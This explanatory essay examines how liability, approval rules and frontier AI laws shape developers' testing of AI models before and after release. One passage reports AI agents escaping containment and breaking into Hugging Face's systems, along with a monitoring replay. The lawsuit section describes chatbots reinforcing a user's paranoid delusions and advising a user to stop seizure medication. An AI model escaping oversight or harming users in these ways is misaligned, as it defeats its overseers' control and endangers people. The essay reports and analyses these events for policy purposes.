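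Lessons from release can benefit outsiders too. A developer that publishes its mistakes bears the embarrassment while its rivals get the information free, so each company has some reason to keep quiet and let another go first. A rule that made every developer publish what it learned from its releases would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, but it might also make some developers search less carefully for problems.

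### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

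OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation is a reasonable explanation for some of the cut, since a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, but it explains less of the cut in the time people have to try things nobody has thought of. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

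The account relies on unnamed people, but it is consistent with the developer's incentives. A developer that delays a release by a month loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, while much of the benefit of the delay goes to others.

OpenAI lost training time and a planned release to the pauses of 2026, which also required extra computing, so it bore more of the burden of caution. Yet SecureBio got only four working days to examine GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The pauses seem to have changed how OpenAI contains and monitors its models more than how long outsiders have to test them.

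OpenAI also replayed its records of the break-in with the new monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had studied this incident before it built the system, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one. But it does suggest that a timely warning was technically possible in July. OpenAI would have had to pay for the monitoring then, and Hugging Face would have got much of the benefit.

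### Why lawsuits may not be enough

The simplest legal remedy is liability, a duty to pay for harm after it happens. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four things that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

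Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the weakness of liability in a formula. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that would do harm *h* then has probability *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. But if the victims sue with probability *q* and the company has assets *y*, the company will minimise *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, because it can't pay more than it owns. A company with $50 billion, facing a possible harm of $500 billion and an even chance of a lawsuit, will behave as though the harm were $25 billion, so it will take some care but far less than it should.

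Both problems arise with AI. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email rarely knows whether a model wrote it, let alone whose model, so *q* is close to zero for fraud. Even a very rich company would have too little money to compensate the victims of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Insurance could make more money available, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from the liability policies they sell to companies.

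Regulation applies whether or not anyone sues. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. If liability is very weak, though, adding it to regulation achieves nothing. For AI, this suggests relying on regulation for catastrophes and on both for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace.

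### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

The companies in Shavell's analysis mostly know what risks they create, but developers of new AI models have to discover them. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models learning both before and after release. In it, a company pays for tests, becomes more or less confident in the product, and has to decide when to stop.

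In an invented example, a company starts out 60% confident that its product is safe. It would abandon the product if its confidence fell to 20%, release it if confidence rose to 90%, and withdraw it if bad news after release lowered confidence to 40%. Without regulation, the company in the model earns the same whether or not the product is harmful, so it releases the product immediately and never withdraws it. Each legal tool changes a different part of this behaviour.

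| Tool | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company pays for as long as a harmful product is on sale, so it has its own reason to test and withdraw | If the company pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, it abandons some good products too early |
| Power to order withdrawal | The regulator removes the product after enough bad news | The company keeps what it earned from a harmful product before that |
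| Approval and withdrawal | The regulator also decides how much evidence release requires | The company still decides whether to go on paying for tests |

The best combination of tools depends on how much the product benefits people other than the company. If those benefits are small, Henry and colleagues recommend using all the tools, with liability discouraging the company from spending too much on products that are unlikely to prove safe. If they are large, the law should drop liability and make approval somewhat easier, or the company may give up on a product many people need. Vaccines have such large benefits, and several governments protected the makers of COVID-19 vaccines from lawsuits. Injured people can still be compensated when liability is dropped. Since the 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by routine vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each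 dose.

An AI developer that stresses how much its models benefit everyone is therefore also arguing for weaker liability. But the recommendation depends on assumptions that suit drugs better than chatbots. Henry and colleagues assume that everyone can see the test results and what is learned after release, but the developer of a hosted model keeps most of the records. They also assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm. A regulator that can't see the evidence, or can act only after the damage is permanent, has to ask for more evidence before release.

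Withdrawal can also be expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only once they begin and which cost something to undo. It examines when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. Such a promise would make little sense when a company releases a model to learn from it, because nobody could then act on the most important lessons.

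### Developers who sincerely expect no harm

Liability is a poor deterrent for a developer that is as sincerely optimistic as Clifford's shipowner. Suppose the developer in the two-period example must pay for all the harm, but believes the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10%. It expects 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−110) = 18.7 from immediate release and 9.9 from testing first. It therefore releases the product immediately, and discovers its mistake only when it has to pay for the harm.

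Guerreiro and colleagues build their 2026 analysis around this kind of disagreement. They quote Altman saying in an interview that AI's risks are real and that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". If developers and society agreed about the risks, making developers pay for all the harm would lead them to test and release as society would want. If developers are more optimistic than society, they still release too readily. A regulator could correct for this by taxing more optimistic developers more, but it can't observe how optimistic they are, and they could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

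This is why the economists want regulators to require a restricted trial before approving a product whose risks are very uncertain. The trial should be smaller than the one an unregulated developer would choose, because the developer ignores most of the harm to others during the trial. If release is irreversible, a trial can't undo a bad decision, so the regulator has to either permit the product or forbid it.

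Two years earlier, Guerreiro and colleagues had instead found that approval was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result when testing was cheap, even for companies that could not pay for all the harm. The results differ largely because the developer in the 2024 version decides how novel to make its algorithm, while in the 2026 version the algorithm already exists. A developer that has this choice and pays for no harm will build something too risky and see whether it is approved. The two results fit together fairly well, because approval controls what reaches the public and liability affects what companies build.

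The 2026 result favors regulators because the economists judge every outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the risk. If that estimate is too high, the same policy will keep good products from people, as Peltzman thought the FDA did. Requiring approval is a good remedy for a developer's overconfidence only if the regulator is better informed or less biased than the developer.

Harm that users do to themselves makes the problem worse. If people overlook the risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot, they will pay as much for it as they would for a harmless one. The developer then loses no customers or revenue, so it has less reason to investigate than if users could see the danger.

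### Suing over chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that GPT-4o was a defective product and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn people of the product's dangers. According to their complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

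If the Raines prove their claim about testing and win because of it, OpenAI will have to pay damages for the time it saved in 2024. The prospect of such damages can encourage companies to investigate risks before release even when no law requires it. The effect is uncertain because the parents also have to show that the model's design contributed to their son's death, and suicide usually has several causes.

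In November 2025, seven more families and users sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit claims that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him, though she took no part in his conversations with it. Another suit claims that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking his seizure medication, according to Business Today.

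These plaintiffs have an advantage over victims of fraud because they know which model was involved and can ask a court to order the developer to hand over the conversations. But a family can only do this if it knows the conversations exist, and Sophie Rottenberg's family at first did not.

A settlement can also keep the lessons private. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. She had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The family avoided a long trial, but other developers and users lost the chance to see the evidence tested in public.

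Liability can discourage testing if a company fears that a worrying result will be used against it in court. Judges can reduce this problem by asking what the company should have known. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge available, so it gains little by avoiding the tests that would have revealed them.

### Europe's exception for undiscoverable defects

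The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products that go on the market after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. Judges can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult.

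Users and bystanders can claim under the directive, but companies can't, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A woman whom Grok had undressed in a picture would probably have to show medically recognised psychological harm, because humiliation alone is not enough.

The directive gives developers a reason to test, though it doesn't require them to. This is partly because manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Since this defence depends on what could have been discovered, a company that skipped an obvious test can't plead ignorance. The relevant period can also include the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that hosts its model has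 reason to keep looking for faults after release.

The strongest reason to learn from release is that some risks can't be discovered beforehand, but this defence may leave people harmed by those risks without compensation. The first people harmed by such a defect would then bear their own losses, even though its discovery makes the product safer for everyone after them.

One argument for the defence is that making a company pay for a danger no test could reveal can't make it test better, and might make it withhold something useful. But liability could make the company release more gradually, since a smaller release means fewer possible claims. A developer can also spread the cost over millions of subscriptions, which an injured user can't do. Van de Poel's condition on compensation would support paying these victims, and a fund like the one for vaccines could pay them without treating the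 developer as careless.

### Laws on frontier AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to investigate the risks of general-purpose models before release. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail. They must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release.

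California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Under the law, companies choose most of their own tests. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

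In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws. OpenAI promises to evaluate models before deployment, and it treats the result of a single test as the least a model can do. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but the company itself judges what is acceptable. It also thinks that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, which is one of its four main categories of severe risk. Even under these laws, then, OpenAI expects to learn about that risk mostly from use.

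The framework counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The lawsuits involve far fewer deaths. European reporting duties cover smaller harms, because a single death can count as a serious incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban, but it requires developers to explain their precautions.

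At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't penalise a company for ignoring it, and an injured person can't use it to claim damages.

| Law or agreement | Investigation before release | Reporting afterwards | Payment to victims |
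|---|---|---|---|
| Raine and similar lawsuits | Encouraged by the risk of losing | No, though trials can reveal evidence | Yes, if the plaintiffs win or settle |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Encouraged, not required | No | Yes, except usually for undiscoverable defects |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Required | Required for serious incidents | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers must publish their methods and a summary of results | Required for critical incidents | No |
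| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Required within 72 hours | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | No legal duty | No |

The reporting laws could still help people who sue. A plaintiff can compare a developer's published safety framework with what the developer did, and a missed test is easier to prove if the developer had promised to run it. Incident reports would often be more useful, but California exempts them from its public records law, so a victim may never learn that the developer had already told the state about the same fault.
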